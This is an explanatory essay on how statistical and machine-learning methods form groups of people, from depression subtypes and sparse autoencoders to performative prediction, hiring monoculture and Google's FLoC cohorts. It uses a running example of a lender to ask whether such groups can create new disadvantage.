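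This doesn't prove that Drysdale's subtypes were wrong. His patients had active, treatment-resistant depression, while 18 percent of the Dutch patients had recovered before their scan. The Dutch study also used a different symptom questionnaire and processed its scans differently. Dinga and colleagues accept that a failure in a different sample is hard to interpret, and that the similar symptoms among Drysdale's extra 92 patients are indirect evidence of a real link between brain and symptoms. Their stronger criticism is that the method can produce near-perfect correlations and distinct groups from data that contain neither. Drysdale's team hadn't tested whether four groups described their patients better than no grouping.

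Dinga and colleagues also argue that the groups might be a bad way to choose treatments even if the brain scores were sound. Suppose 80 percent of patients in one subtype respond to a treatment, compared with 20 percent in the next. If a patient's score moved slightly across the boundary, her predicted chance of responding would fall from 80 to 20 percent, although her real chance would probably have hardly changed. Using the scores directly would avoid this jump. Doctors already do something similar with blood pressure, a continuous measure whose cutoffs they can move as they learn more.

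More recent research has started from fewer measurements. In 2024, *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reported subtypes based on a small number of brain circuits chosen on theoretical grounds, which leaves less room for chance patterns. Patients with one subtype did better than other patients with behavioural treatment, and patients with another did better with the antidepressant venlafaxine. The researchers advise caution because theirs is the first study of its kind. Different responses to treatment would make the subtypes useful to doctors, but they aren't evidence of gaps between the subtypes, since patients at opposite ends of a smooth scale could also respond differently.

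### A stable cluster of applicants

The lender could apply the same tests to its own applicants. Suppose it clusters all 10,000 by how they use their phones, without looking at who defaulted, and finds a clump of 800. It could cluster a random subset of these applicants, and then next year's applicants, to see whether the clump reappears. It could also compare the gap around the clump with the gaps the program finds in simulated applicants who form no clumps. Finally, it could change the units or drop a variable to see how much the result depends on its own choices.

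If the clump passed all these tests, the lender could fairly say that it hadn't created the group by choosing a cutoff. Applicants would combine these habits more often than chance would explain, and few would fall in between. That would come close to meeting Slater's test, which requires only that some of a group's properties be a reliable sign of the rest. It wouldn't meet Boyd's, because the lender still wouldn't know what keeps the habits together. It also wouldn't show that this was the most important division among the applicants, who might form equally clear but different clumps by rent and family size.

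The cluster wouldn't by itself give the lender a reason to refuse anyone, because the program had no data on defaults. If 52 of the 800 failed to repay, their default rate would be 6.5 percent, the same as for all applicants, so the group would be real but useless for predicting default. A score can also predict default well when applicants are spread smoothly along it, with no clusters.

A cluster may also be clear because of how other people treat its members. A program with records of where early modern French villagers lived, what work they did and which church door they used would easily have found the Cagots, and found them again in the next village and the next generation. Those results would have been good evidence that the Cagots were a distinct group and that their neighbours kept them strictly apart.

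## Can the groupings inside a model be found and named?

A lender that clusters applicants by typing rhythm and screen brightness knows which habits it used to form the clusters. It knows much less about a neural network's embedding, because the numbers have no labels. The network may place 800 people far along one direction in the embedding, and the lender may be unable to tell what they have in common.

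A grouping that nobody can describe is hard to defend or contest. The lender's managers can't argue that it is relevant or check whether it reflects a past wrong, and a refused applicant can't show that it doesn't apply to her. Wachter counts the lack of a word for a group among the things that put it beyond people's control. Several research teams are trying to extract such groupings from models and name them, but they can miss a grouping, or find it and give it the wrong name.

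### Breaking an embedding into parts

A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another model's embeddings. It rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few components from a long list. Suppose a shop represents each customer by two numbers. A pure dog lover is at (1, 0) and a pure new parent at (0.6, 0.8), so a customer who is 70 percent dog lover and 30 percent new parent is at

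0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24).

The amounts in the mixture, 0.7 and 0.3, have to be calculated from 0.88 and 0.24 together. The first is 0.88 − 0.75 × 0.24, and the second is 1.25 × 0.24. A sparse autoencoder has to learn both the directions and this arithmetic from the embeddings alone.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, use the formula

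û = W_dec × ReLU(W_enc × u + b),

where u is the embedding. The weights W_enc and offsets b turn it into one score per component, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. W_dec holds a direction for each component. Adding up these directions in proportion to the scores gives û, a reconstruction of u. Training minimises

‖û − u‖² + λ × (sum of the scores).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises high scores, which pushes most of them to zero. The analyst chooses λ, the weight on the second term, but does not specify dogs or babies as categories. Each component is a scale on which a customer can score 0.1 or 0.9, for example.

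### Amazon's types of customer

Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, claim that the embeddings companies use for recommendations are mixtures of behavioural types that people can understand, such as dog lovers or binge-watchers. Their argument is simplest when a customer's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the things she bought. If 70 percent of her purchases are typical of dog lovers and 30 percent are typical of new parents, her embedding will be close to a 70/30 mixture of the average embeddings for those two types. Many neural networks do more than take averages, and for those the argument is only suggestive.

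To test it, the researchers had language models describe 75 types of customer, such as marathon runners and candle makers, and invent purchase histories for 100,000 customers. Each customer combined two to six types, and between 5 and 20 percent of the purchases were unrelated to any of them. The researchers turned the histories into embeddings and trained an autoencoder with 300 components. They counted a type as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some component's direction was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

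When the embeddings came from the kind of neural network that recommends products, the autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types, and a method based on k-means recovered about half. Principal component analysis recovered none, because its components have to be at right angles to each other and the types aren't.

The autoencoder was worse at measuring how much of each type a customer had. The similarity between the estimated and true mixtures averaged 0.58, while the best possible linear method would have reached 0.78. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her needs an accurate estimate of her own mixture as well as a correct list of types.

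Kozaczuk and colleagues had made these customers as mixtures of types, so they also used two real data sets, one with 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 Americans and the other with a million film ratings by 6,040 people. Nobody knows the true types in either data set, so they tested whether they could use the components' names to find people.

A language model named each component after comparing the records of ten people who scored high on it with those of ten who didn't score on it at all. It wrote a name such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", a short description and a confidence score. When someone searched for a group such as new parents, another language model picked the components whose names seemed relevant, and the program ranked customers by their scores on those components.

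The shoppers had also answered a survey, in which 226 of 4,373 reported becoming parents in 2021. In searches for new parents and for people who had moved house, people who fit the search were on average 5.3 times as common at the top of the ranking as in a random selection. The figure was 4.3 for k-means and 2.1 for comparing the search words with the names of the product categories people had bought.

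On the film data, the autoencoder and k-means found audiences such as Hitchcock fans about equally well, so more than one way of dividing people can produce groups with useful names. The autoencoder's descriptions overlapped less. For fans of *Jurassic Park*, the top five k-means groups were all variations on comedy, while the autoencoder's top five included thrillers, action films and science fiction.

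### Types that split and merge

Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that behavioural types have no fixed size, since anyone can merge two types or split one into several. An autoencoder may do this too. In the two-number example, the customer at (0.88, 0.24) is 0.91 from the origin. A single component for "new parents with dogs" could represent her with a score of 0.91, while the two original components require scores of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. If many customers have this mixture and the autoencoder has spare components, the penalty on high scores favours the extra type.

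Splitting affected the test with invented customers. In one version, the typical correlation between a component and its closest true type rose from about 0.35 to about 0.70 when the researchers merged components that pointed in similar directions. They could tell that merging helped because they had a list of 75 types to compare with. No such list exists for real shoppers, and the researchers accept that the level of detail for them depends on the network that produced the embeddings.

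This makes it hard to treat the types as divisions fixed by nature. Similarly, the jumps between genetic clusters at oceans and mountains were real, but researchers chose the number of groups. Khalidi could accept both "dog lovers" and "new parents with dogs" as kinds, because he thinks the world has many more divisions than anyone could use. But if a type can be any size, almost any component will count as one, so finding types is weak evidence of real kinds.

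The survey is better evidence, at least for a few components. Having a baby wasn't in the purchase records, so people who scored high on the relevant components shared something that the embedding didn't contain. Slater's test checks for this kind of connection.

There may also be more than one good way to divide up a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model matches verbs to their subjects. They accounted for almost all of this behaviour with about 200 of the model's own neurons, a description as compact as the one they got from autoencoder components.

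### Good names for near-random components

A component can have a fitting name even if the autoencoder has learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the internal numbers of language models. In one version, they forced every component to stay close to a random starting direction. One language model named the components, and another used the names to guess which passages would activate them. The guesses were right about 87 percent of the time for the near-random components and 90 percent for ordinary ones.

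Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common, so rare groupings are the most likely to go unnoticed. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

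Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a simplified autoencoder generally can't recover the true features in full unless they are so rare that two hardly ever occur together. In one of their examples, an embedding of two numbers has to represent three features. The first feature has the first number to itself, and the other two push the second number in opposite directions. If the true amounts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the embedding is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder then returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the largest feature looks minor and the third disappears.

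Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon tested the near-random version on their invented customers. It performed as well as the ordinary autoencoder only when there were far more components than numbers in the embedding. Korznikov's team had used 32 components for every number, but the Amazon team used only four on its real data, so it skipped the check there. That reasoning is reasonable for the invented customers, but the check is easy to run, and real customers may differ from invented ones in ways that would change the result.

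Cui's proof is compatible with the recovery of 73 types. The autoencoder in the example above gets all three directions right but the amounts wrong, and roughly the same thing happened with the invented customers.

### A language model's picture of its user

Language models also group people, because they adapt their answers to users who have never described themselves. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a trait from a model's internal numbers, on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. The probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers also built a dashboard where users could see these estimates and change them.

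*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) connects such internal pictures to what models recommend. Yan, Wu and Le gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or teenage slang, and then asked for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none. In the conditions where recommendations clearly changed, a larger difference in a model's internal numbers usually went with a larger change in its recommendations, with a correlation as high as 0.87.

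A model's picture of a user can affect her even when it is wrong, so researchers often check their readings of that picture against the model's behaviour rather than the facts about her. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to answer plain-language questions about what a model has inferred. They tested which gender the model had assumed by, for example, having it write a made-up Wikipedia entry about the user. On real conversations, the decoder's answers matched the assumed gender 73 percent of the time and the user's actual gender 61 percent of the time. Choi and colleagues doubt that a model's "true" representation of a trait is always well defined.

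In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models answer multiple-choice questions about the user after real conversations. The questions covered 13 attributes, including income, political orientation and trust in AI. They then compressed each model's internal numbers into 128 numbers from which they could reproduce its answers.

Researchers found that a probe can have the right name and still miss what a model does with real people. Probes trained on explicit cues about the user scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar examples but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations.

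Some of the names also separated attributes that were nearly the same in the models. Hostile intent, distrust of AI, low tolerance of its errors and a hostile manner all lay along almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, and no ordinary word covers all four. In one model, edits meant to change a single attribute succeeded 78 percent of the time, but they also changed the model's answers about each of the other attributes 37 percent of the time on average.

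Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their list of attributes shapes what they can find. If a model treated people who type in short bursts as a group, none of the 13 questions would reveal it.

### What the judges saw

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, describes a study in which people named a pattern that an algorithm had found. The study looked at judges in a North Carolina county who decide whether to jail people between arrest and trial. An algorithm that saw only a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Race and other demographic traits didn't fully explain the algorithm's predictions, and neither did features psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy or dominant a face looks.

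To find out what the algorithm was using, the economists generated artificial faces and altered them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. People who compared the altered versions often said they differed in grooming. Other people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and the economists found that judges had jailed well-groomed defendants less often. When the economists repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, people noticed that some faces were heavier. Judges had also jailed heavy-faced defendants less often.

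No earlier theory of judges' decisions had listed either feature, although everyone knows what a well-groomed person looks like. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position* about sparse autoencoders, which they consider most useful for finding concepts that researchers couldn't have specified beforehand. Such a concept may still be familiar, since a researcher might know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines.

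Once the features have names, a defence lawyer can object to judges jailing people for looking unkempt, an objection that would be hard to make to an unnamed pattern of pixels. Grooming may be a proxy for something else, such as poverty, and the two names didn't account for everything the algorithm had picked up. But they describe how people look, so they avoid the phrenologists' mistake of inferring character from appearance.

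### Does the name describe the grouping?

Ludwig and Mullainathan checked the names they chose by giving them to people who hadn't seen the algorithm's predictions, and by looking for what the first name left out. Automatic naming doesn't always include such checks, and it can easily make an unfamiliar grouping look like a familiar one.

In the Amazon study, for example, some components of the film data had names that described a taste, but high scorers on them simply watched a lot of films. When the researchers compared these people with others who watched just as much, no genre or decade stood out, so they renamed the components "heavy-watcher engagement axis". For the shopping data, they had told the naming model to identify people by life stage, lifestyle or household, so it was likely to describe a recognisable sort of person whether or not that was the best description.

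Kozaczuk and colleagues also tried a second naming model on one version of the shopping data. The two models' names for the same component were much more alike than their names for different components, so the names weren't random. But with the second model, the autoencoder's lead over its closest rival in finding new parents and movers shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03, on the scale where the autoencoder had averaged 5.3. They conclude that part of the autoencoder's advantage came from how the models named and selected components.

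The main searches also left out components whose names had a confidence score below 0.6, which were about a third of the components in the film data. Kozaczuk and colleagues expect a richer vocabulary to make sense of these, but they haven't tested this. The main results therefore exclude the groupings that are hardest to name, which are the ones Wachter worries about most. When the researchers put these components back into the film searches, the autoencoder and k-means were still about equally good at finding audiences, but that doesn't show whether the doubtful names were right.

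The lender could make the same mistake with the 800. Suppose a naming program compares some of them with other applicants and returns "night workers". The lender then asks all 10,000 applicants about their jobs:

| | Fit the typing pattern | Don't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Night workers | 500 people, 60 defaults (12%) | 1,000 people, 60 defaults (6%) |
| Everyone else | 300 people, 36 defaults (12%) | 8,200 people, 492 defaults (6%) |

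The name "night workers" describes most of the 800 and only 11 percent of the others. But among people who fit the typing pattern, night workers default no more often than the rest, and the same is true among people who don't fit it. Night workers as a whole default at 8 percent and everyone else at 6.2 percent because more night workers fit the pattern. If the lender tells a woman it refused her because she works nights, she could find a day job, keep her typing habits and be refused again.

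The lender could adopt the name as its rule and refuse all night workers, which would at least give applicants a criterion they understand. It would then refuse 1,000 people whom the model would have accepted, and accept 300 whom the model would have refused. At a loss of €1,000 per default and a profit of €100 per repaid loan, the new rule would avoid €120,000 in losses but give up €138,000 in profit. The original grouping saved the lender €25,600, but the lender can't use those savings to justify the rule that would replace it.

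## Can a model's use of a grouping create a disadvantaged group?

On several theories, the 800 have only a weak complaint of discrimination because only the lender treats them differently. Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether membership affects how people treat one another in many settings, Khaitan asks whether the disadvantage is large and lasting, and Zeiser asks whether it is systematic. The answers can change if using the grouping makes the 800 poorer or leads other people to avoid them, so a grouping that is harmless today may become harmful. Supporters of these theories would then have to consider the likely effects of using the grouping as well as its members' current position.

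If the lender's refusals cause some of the defaults, the default rate is weaker evidence that the lender was right to refuse. This matters a great deal to anyone who defends a grouping by its accuracy. It matters less to Wachter and Eidelson, who think the first woman the lender refuses may already have a complaint.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast they trusted and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this kind of influence performativity. It can make a prediction come true. For example, a video site predicts that someone will like a video and shows it prominently, which leads them to watch it. Performativity can also make a prediction fail. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on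 a road, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. A square graph can illustrate this, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the rising diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

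Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Usually, researchers assume that the data stay the same whatever model they choose. Perdomo and colleagues instead wrote D(θ) for the data that result from using model θ, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. A model θ* is stable if no other model does better on the data that θ* produces:

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ.

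Risk(θ, D(θ)) is a model's error on its own data. A model is optimal if this error is the lowest among all models. A stable model needn't be optimal.

Suppose the lender now refuses all 800, and each of them borrows from a more expensive lender. Assume that the higher payments raise their default rate from the 12 percent it would have been on ordinary loans to 18 percent, so 144 of them default instead of 96. Assume also that the first lender sees these results through a credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders. Everyone else still defaults at 6 percent. People who fit the pattern used to default twice as often as the rest and now default three times as often, so the grouping looks better founded than before.

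The loop can keep a grouping in place after its original cause has gone. Suppose the failing delivery company caused all the extra defaults and has now closed. Next year's 800 would default at 6 percent on ordinary loans, but the lender refuses them, so they take expensive credit, which adds six points, and 12 percent default. A lender that predicts 12 percent and refuses anyone above 10 percent will be right every year. If it predicted 6 percent, it would lend to them and also be right every year, so both predictions are stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it.

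The prediction of 6 percent is better even by the lender's own measure. If error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), predicting 12 percent gives an error of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106, and predicting 6 percent gives 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056. The lender can't discover this without lending to some of the people it refuses. Low error is also an unsafe goal, because a lender with terms so harsh that everyone defaulted could predict default with no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it steering when a company improves its predictions by changing the people it predicts, rather than by learning more about them.

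Feedback can also fade. Suppose the lender charges the 800 more instead of refusing them, and every point of predicted risk above 6 percent adds half a point to their default rate. It predicts 12 percent and sees 9. It retrains, predicts 9 and sees 7.5, and so on down towards 6. If every point added one and a half points, the rate would climb from 12 to 15 to 19.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

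ε < γ/β,

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β is how much the slope of the error depends on the data. A lender with a cutoff gets no such guarantee, because a tiny change in a score near 10 percent can turn a loan into a refusal.

Perdomo (2025) has since proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. The lender that correctly predicts 12 percent every year is a good example of a prediction that is accurate but undesirable.

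The example doesn't show how often this happens to real borrowers. Predictions about people are not always performative, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, holds that they are. The lender made all 10,000 loans in its trial year regardless of what the model predicted, so the predictions changed nothing. The six extra points are also an assumption, and they would disappear if the 800 could get the same terms from another lender. But the basic theory may understate the damage, because it assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before. A default on an expensive loan may stay on a borrower's record for years after the lender has stopped using the model.

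### Three claims about a new group

Warnings that algorithms create new disadvantaged groups often combine three claims: many firms refuse the same people, those people share a feature that somebody could describe, and others come to treat them as a group. Each of the first two can be true without the next. If a bank, a landlord and an employer use unrelated models, all three will refuse a few unlucky people who have nothing else in common. People whose surnames begin with W share an obvious feature and may lose out in many alphabetical queues, but others don't treat them as a group.

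### Do different firms refuse the same people?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting an algorithm that is more accurate than their own. In their model, as Hedden and Raghavan describe it, two firms each hire one candidate, taking turns in random order.

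An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three people. Ada is worth 2 to a firm, Ben 1 and Cem 0. Every algorithm either ranks them correctly or puts Ada last. Each firm's own algorithm makes this mistake 20 percent of the time, independently of the other's, while an algorithm they could both buy makes it 6 percent of the time. Each firm does better if it buys that algorithm, whatever its rival does. Its average hire is worth 1.56 instead of 1.46 if the rival keeps its own algorithm, and 1.44 instead of 1.42 if the rival buys too. But if both buy, Ada goes without a job 6 percent of the time. If both kept their own algorithms, she would go without a job only when both put her last, which happens 4 percent of the time, and the average hire would be worth 1.46 instead of 1.44.

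The theorem is about the quality of hires, and when three people compete for two jobs, someone is always left out. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies the people left out. It measures "outcome homogenization", which is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the earlier example, two lenders each refuse 800 of 10,000 applicants, so if their refusals were independent, we would expect 64 people to be refused by both. If 300 people are actually refused by both, the measure is 300/64, or about 4.7. If the lenders share one model, they refuse the same 800 people, and the measure is 800/64, or 12.5.

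Monoculture in this strict sense does occur. Bommasani and colleagues report that 700 companies used hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue, though vendors may adapt a product to each client. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers can afford to build their own system. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing only some components, such as training data, has a similar effect. They trained three models on American census data to predict whether a person had a job, how her income compared with the poverty line, and whether she had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from those of different people in the same survey. They ran a similar test on German loan contracts.

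Models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people, although their overall error rates were almost identical to those of the other models. Sharing a large pretrained model, however, had no consistent effect, and in tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people most often. These experiments differ considerably from a lender's refusals, because the models were predicting different things about each person and any wrong answer counted as a failure, even one in the person's favour.

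In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial systems at a time on eleven data sets of text, faces and speech. On one set of spoken digits, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9 percent. In all eleven data sets, the three systems failed together more often than independent errors would predict.

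Improvements to individual systems did little for the people whom every system failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, only about 10 percent of the mistakes it corrected were in cases that both rivals also got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of the mistakes it could have corrected. On one data set, Amazon's system corrected 78 of these shared failures and introduced 78 new ones.

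Some shared failures happen because a case is hard for anyone. Toups and colleagues found more shared failures on pictures of faces that human labellers disagreed about, but they also found some on pictures that nearly all the labellers agreed about. When two dermatologists and two models judged 656 pictures of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. So coinciding decisions aren't new, and an audit of models needs to compare them with humans.

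Language models, which some employers now use to screen applicants, also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

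Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them may have been rightly rejected by every firm, because all the firms in each simulation were filling the same job and some résumés may not have suited it.

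The results looked different when Kim and colleagues simulated hiring instead of interviews. With 30 firms, 60 applicants and one job per firm, using the same model everywhere couldn't reduce the number of people hired, and those who were hired got jobs they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used one model, but about seven times as likely when firms ranked at random. Sharing a model therefore protects people who can't apply widely, but it also means that someone the model ranks low gains little by applying to more firms. Firms made their best hires when they used the newest models, which were more alike than models picked at random, so firms may have little commercial reason to diversify.

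In the most recent of these studies, *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from different companies choose between pairs of applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a program for continuing text into a useful assistant. Each model judged each pair 20 times, and an applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her fewer than ten times. Random choices would have excluded about 0.2 percent of applicants. The models excluded 5.6 percent before post-training and 17.3 percent after it. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise to models getting better at recognising who suits a job, which helps employers but means that nearly all the models reject the same people.

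Together these studies are good evidence that different models' decisions agree far more often than they would by chance. The hiring evidence comes from simulations, with invented profiles in Bone's study and public résumés in Kim's, so it doesn't show how many real applicants are rejected by every employer.

### Do the people refused have something in common?

Bommasani and colleagues checked whether the models in their census experiment failed the same racial groups as well as the same individuals. They found little sign of shared failures by race. Their measure of shared failures stayed near 1 for racial groups but was clearly higher for individuals. Averages over large groups leave out a lot of detail, but the result suggests that several systems can repeatedly fail a person without her race explaining why.

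Familiar traits did matter in the two other studies. In the dermatology test, the share of pictures that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points higher than independent errors would produce for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points lower for the lightest. The dermatologists' shared errors didn't vary significantly with skin tone. In the hiring test, Bone and colleagues made eight versions of each profile, using names and graduation years to signal different races, sexes and ages. After post-training, models excluded 20.1 percent of the older versions and 14.5 percent of the younger ones.

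Auditors already know to look for skin tone and age, though, and the 800 have no such label. Even the younger applicants were excluded 14.5 percent of the time, so age can't account for most exclusions. Measures of how well a profile matched the job explained 16.5 percent of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, and race, sex and age explained 1.6 percent. The remainder includes chance and details of fit that the measures missed. It could also include some odd feature that counted against applicants in all ten models and that nobody checked. Bone and colleagues weren't looking for an unnamed group, and their figures don't show whether one exists.

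### Does anyone treat them as a group?

Mann and Matzner (2020), in *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, describe how a system's treatment of people might turn a statistical set into a social group. They imagine a profiling system that regularly picks out the same travellers for extra checks. The travellers lose time and come under suspicion. Mann and Matzner call this kind of disadvantage emergent discrimination, and they think it can occur even if the system makes no mistakes.

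In this imagined case, unlike the lender's, guards and other passengers can see who has to step out of the queue. When a woman's loan application fails on her phone, nobody else sees it, and she doesn't know about the other 799. For other people to treat the 800 as a group, they would need some way to recognise a member, such as a score that the lender sells to landlords or a name that comes into common use. Something like this has happened with "subprime", which lenders used for loans to people with poor credit records and newspapers later applied to the borrowers themselves. But people can form opinions about a poor credit record much more easily than about a typing rhythm.

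None of the experiments on coinciding decisions tests this claim, because none measures how anyone treats the people the models reject. Hacking's looping effect shows that classifications can change people, but the patients in his best-known example had a named diagnosis and doctors who believed in it.

### An audit across several firms

A lender can't see its competitors' refusals, so it can't tell on its own that they all turn away the same people. Laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 require companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had done relatively little work across several firms. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different firms' biases match. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an auditor needs only the systems' outputs but has to link each person's results across firms, which privacy rules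 may prevent.

Suppose a regulator has ten lenders run their models on the same 10,000 applications, with codes in place of names. Each model refuses 8 percent. If the refusals were independent, about six people would be refused by at least five lenders. If 400 people are, the regulator could check how many of them have low incomes or large debts, since sensible lenders would all refuse some of those. It could then search half of the remaining people for a shared feature and test any pattern it finds on the other half. As with the subtypes of depression, it should also shuffle the records and repeat the search to see how often a pattern turns up by chance.

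The lenders would have to start lending to some of the people they refuse to find out whether refusals make them worse off. Say they offer ordinary loans to a random 400 of the 800 and refuse the other 400, who borrow elsewhere at higher rates. If 24 people in the first half default and 48 in the second, the gap is about three times its standard error, and the refusals probably caused the extra defaults. If both halves default at 12 percent, the difference the lenders found was already there. The experiment leaves the people still refused no worse off, because the lenders would otherwise have refused all 800.

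Loan records can't show whether anyone treats the 800 as a group. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment with Jamal and Greg, sending landlords pairs of applications that are identical except that one carries the lender's label for people who fit the pattern. If landlords reply less often to the labelled applicants, the grouping has begun to matter outside lending. If they reply equally often, but the loan experiment shows that refusals raise defaults year after year, the 800 may be systematically disadvantaged in Zeiser's sense without being socially salient in Lippert-Rasmussen's.

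## Can protection reach groups that no list names?

A law that protected every group equally would forbid lenders to refuse anyone, because any set of people is a group in the widest sense. If a lender refuses only Gus out of the four applicants in the clustering example, the set containing him alone has a refusal rate of 100 percent, and the set of Dora, Emil and Fay has a rate of zero. The same happens with 10,000 applicants, since the people a lender refuses always form a set with a refusal rate of 100 percent. Lawmakers who want to protect people like the 800 therefore have to choose which groups count, or make protection depend on something other than group membership.

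### Screening for sensitive topics

A company can check whether a grouping correlates with traits the company already regards as sensitive, and use the grouping if it doesn't. Google did this in 2021 with FLoC, a system it tested in its Chrome browser. Advertisers often use cookies, small files that websites store in a browser, to follow people from site to site. Under FLoC, the browser would instead put each user in a cohort of thousands of people with similar browsing histories, and advertisers would see only the cohort's number.

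Nobody decided what the cohorts would have in common. The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering* explains that the browser took the sites someone had visited in the past week and turned each site's name into a fixed list of random-looking numbers. It then added the lists together and kept only the sign of each total. For example, a gardening site at (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and a news site at (−0.2, −0.9, 0.4) add up to (0.6, −1.4, 0.5), which gives the code 101. People who visit many of the same sites tend to get similar codes. Google split users by the first digit of their codes, then by the second, and so on, as long as both resulting groups had at least 2,000 of the users it was counting. This produced 33,872 cohorts.

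Google promised in a list of frequently asked questions that cohorts would not be based on sensitive categories such as race, religion or sexuality. To keep that promise, it looked at visits to websites on sensitive topics, including medicine, politics and religion. It blocked a cohort if, for any such topic,

share of the cohort visiting − share of all users visiting > 0.1.

If 5 percent of all users visited sites on some topic, the test blocked a cohort in which 16 percent did, but not one in which 14 percent did. It removed 792 cohorts, or about 2.3 percent.

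Because the test used a difference and not a ratio, it was lenient about rare topics. If 1 percent of all users visited sites on a topic and 10 percent of a cohort did, the cohort passed, even though its members were ten times as likely as users overall to visit them. The test also depended on Google's own list. Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* pointed out that Google would decide which cohorts to suppress. In *Early design review for the FLoC API*, a reviewer for W3C, which sets web standards, wanted a lasting record of the sensitive categories that didn't depend on a single company, and asked whether the categories should differ between regions.

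Google's test covered websites, not the people who visited them, so it could have let through a cohort made up mostly of one race. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, checked for this by running the FLoC method on a year of browsing records from more than 90,000 American devices. Racial and income groups clearly differed in the sites they visited. Yet cohorts that over-represented one of these groups by more than ten percentage points were no more common than if people had been assigned to cohorts at random.

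That result offers limited reassurance. Berke and Calacci suggest three explanations: the differences in browsing were too small to matter, the method grouped people by interests unrelated to race and income, or it didn't group people effectively. If the last is right, the cohorts passed because they were close to meaningless. Large random groups would pass this kind of test too, and a company could still charge one of them more than another.

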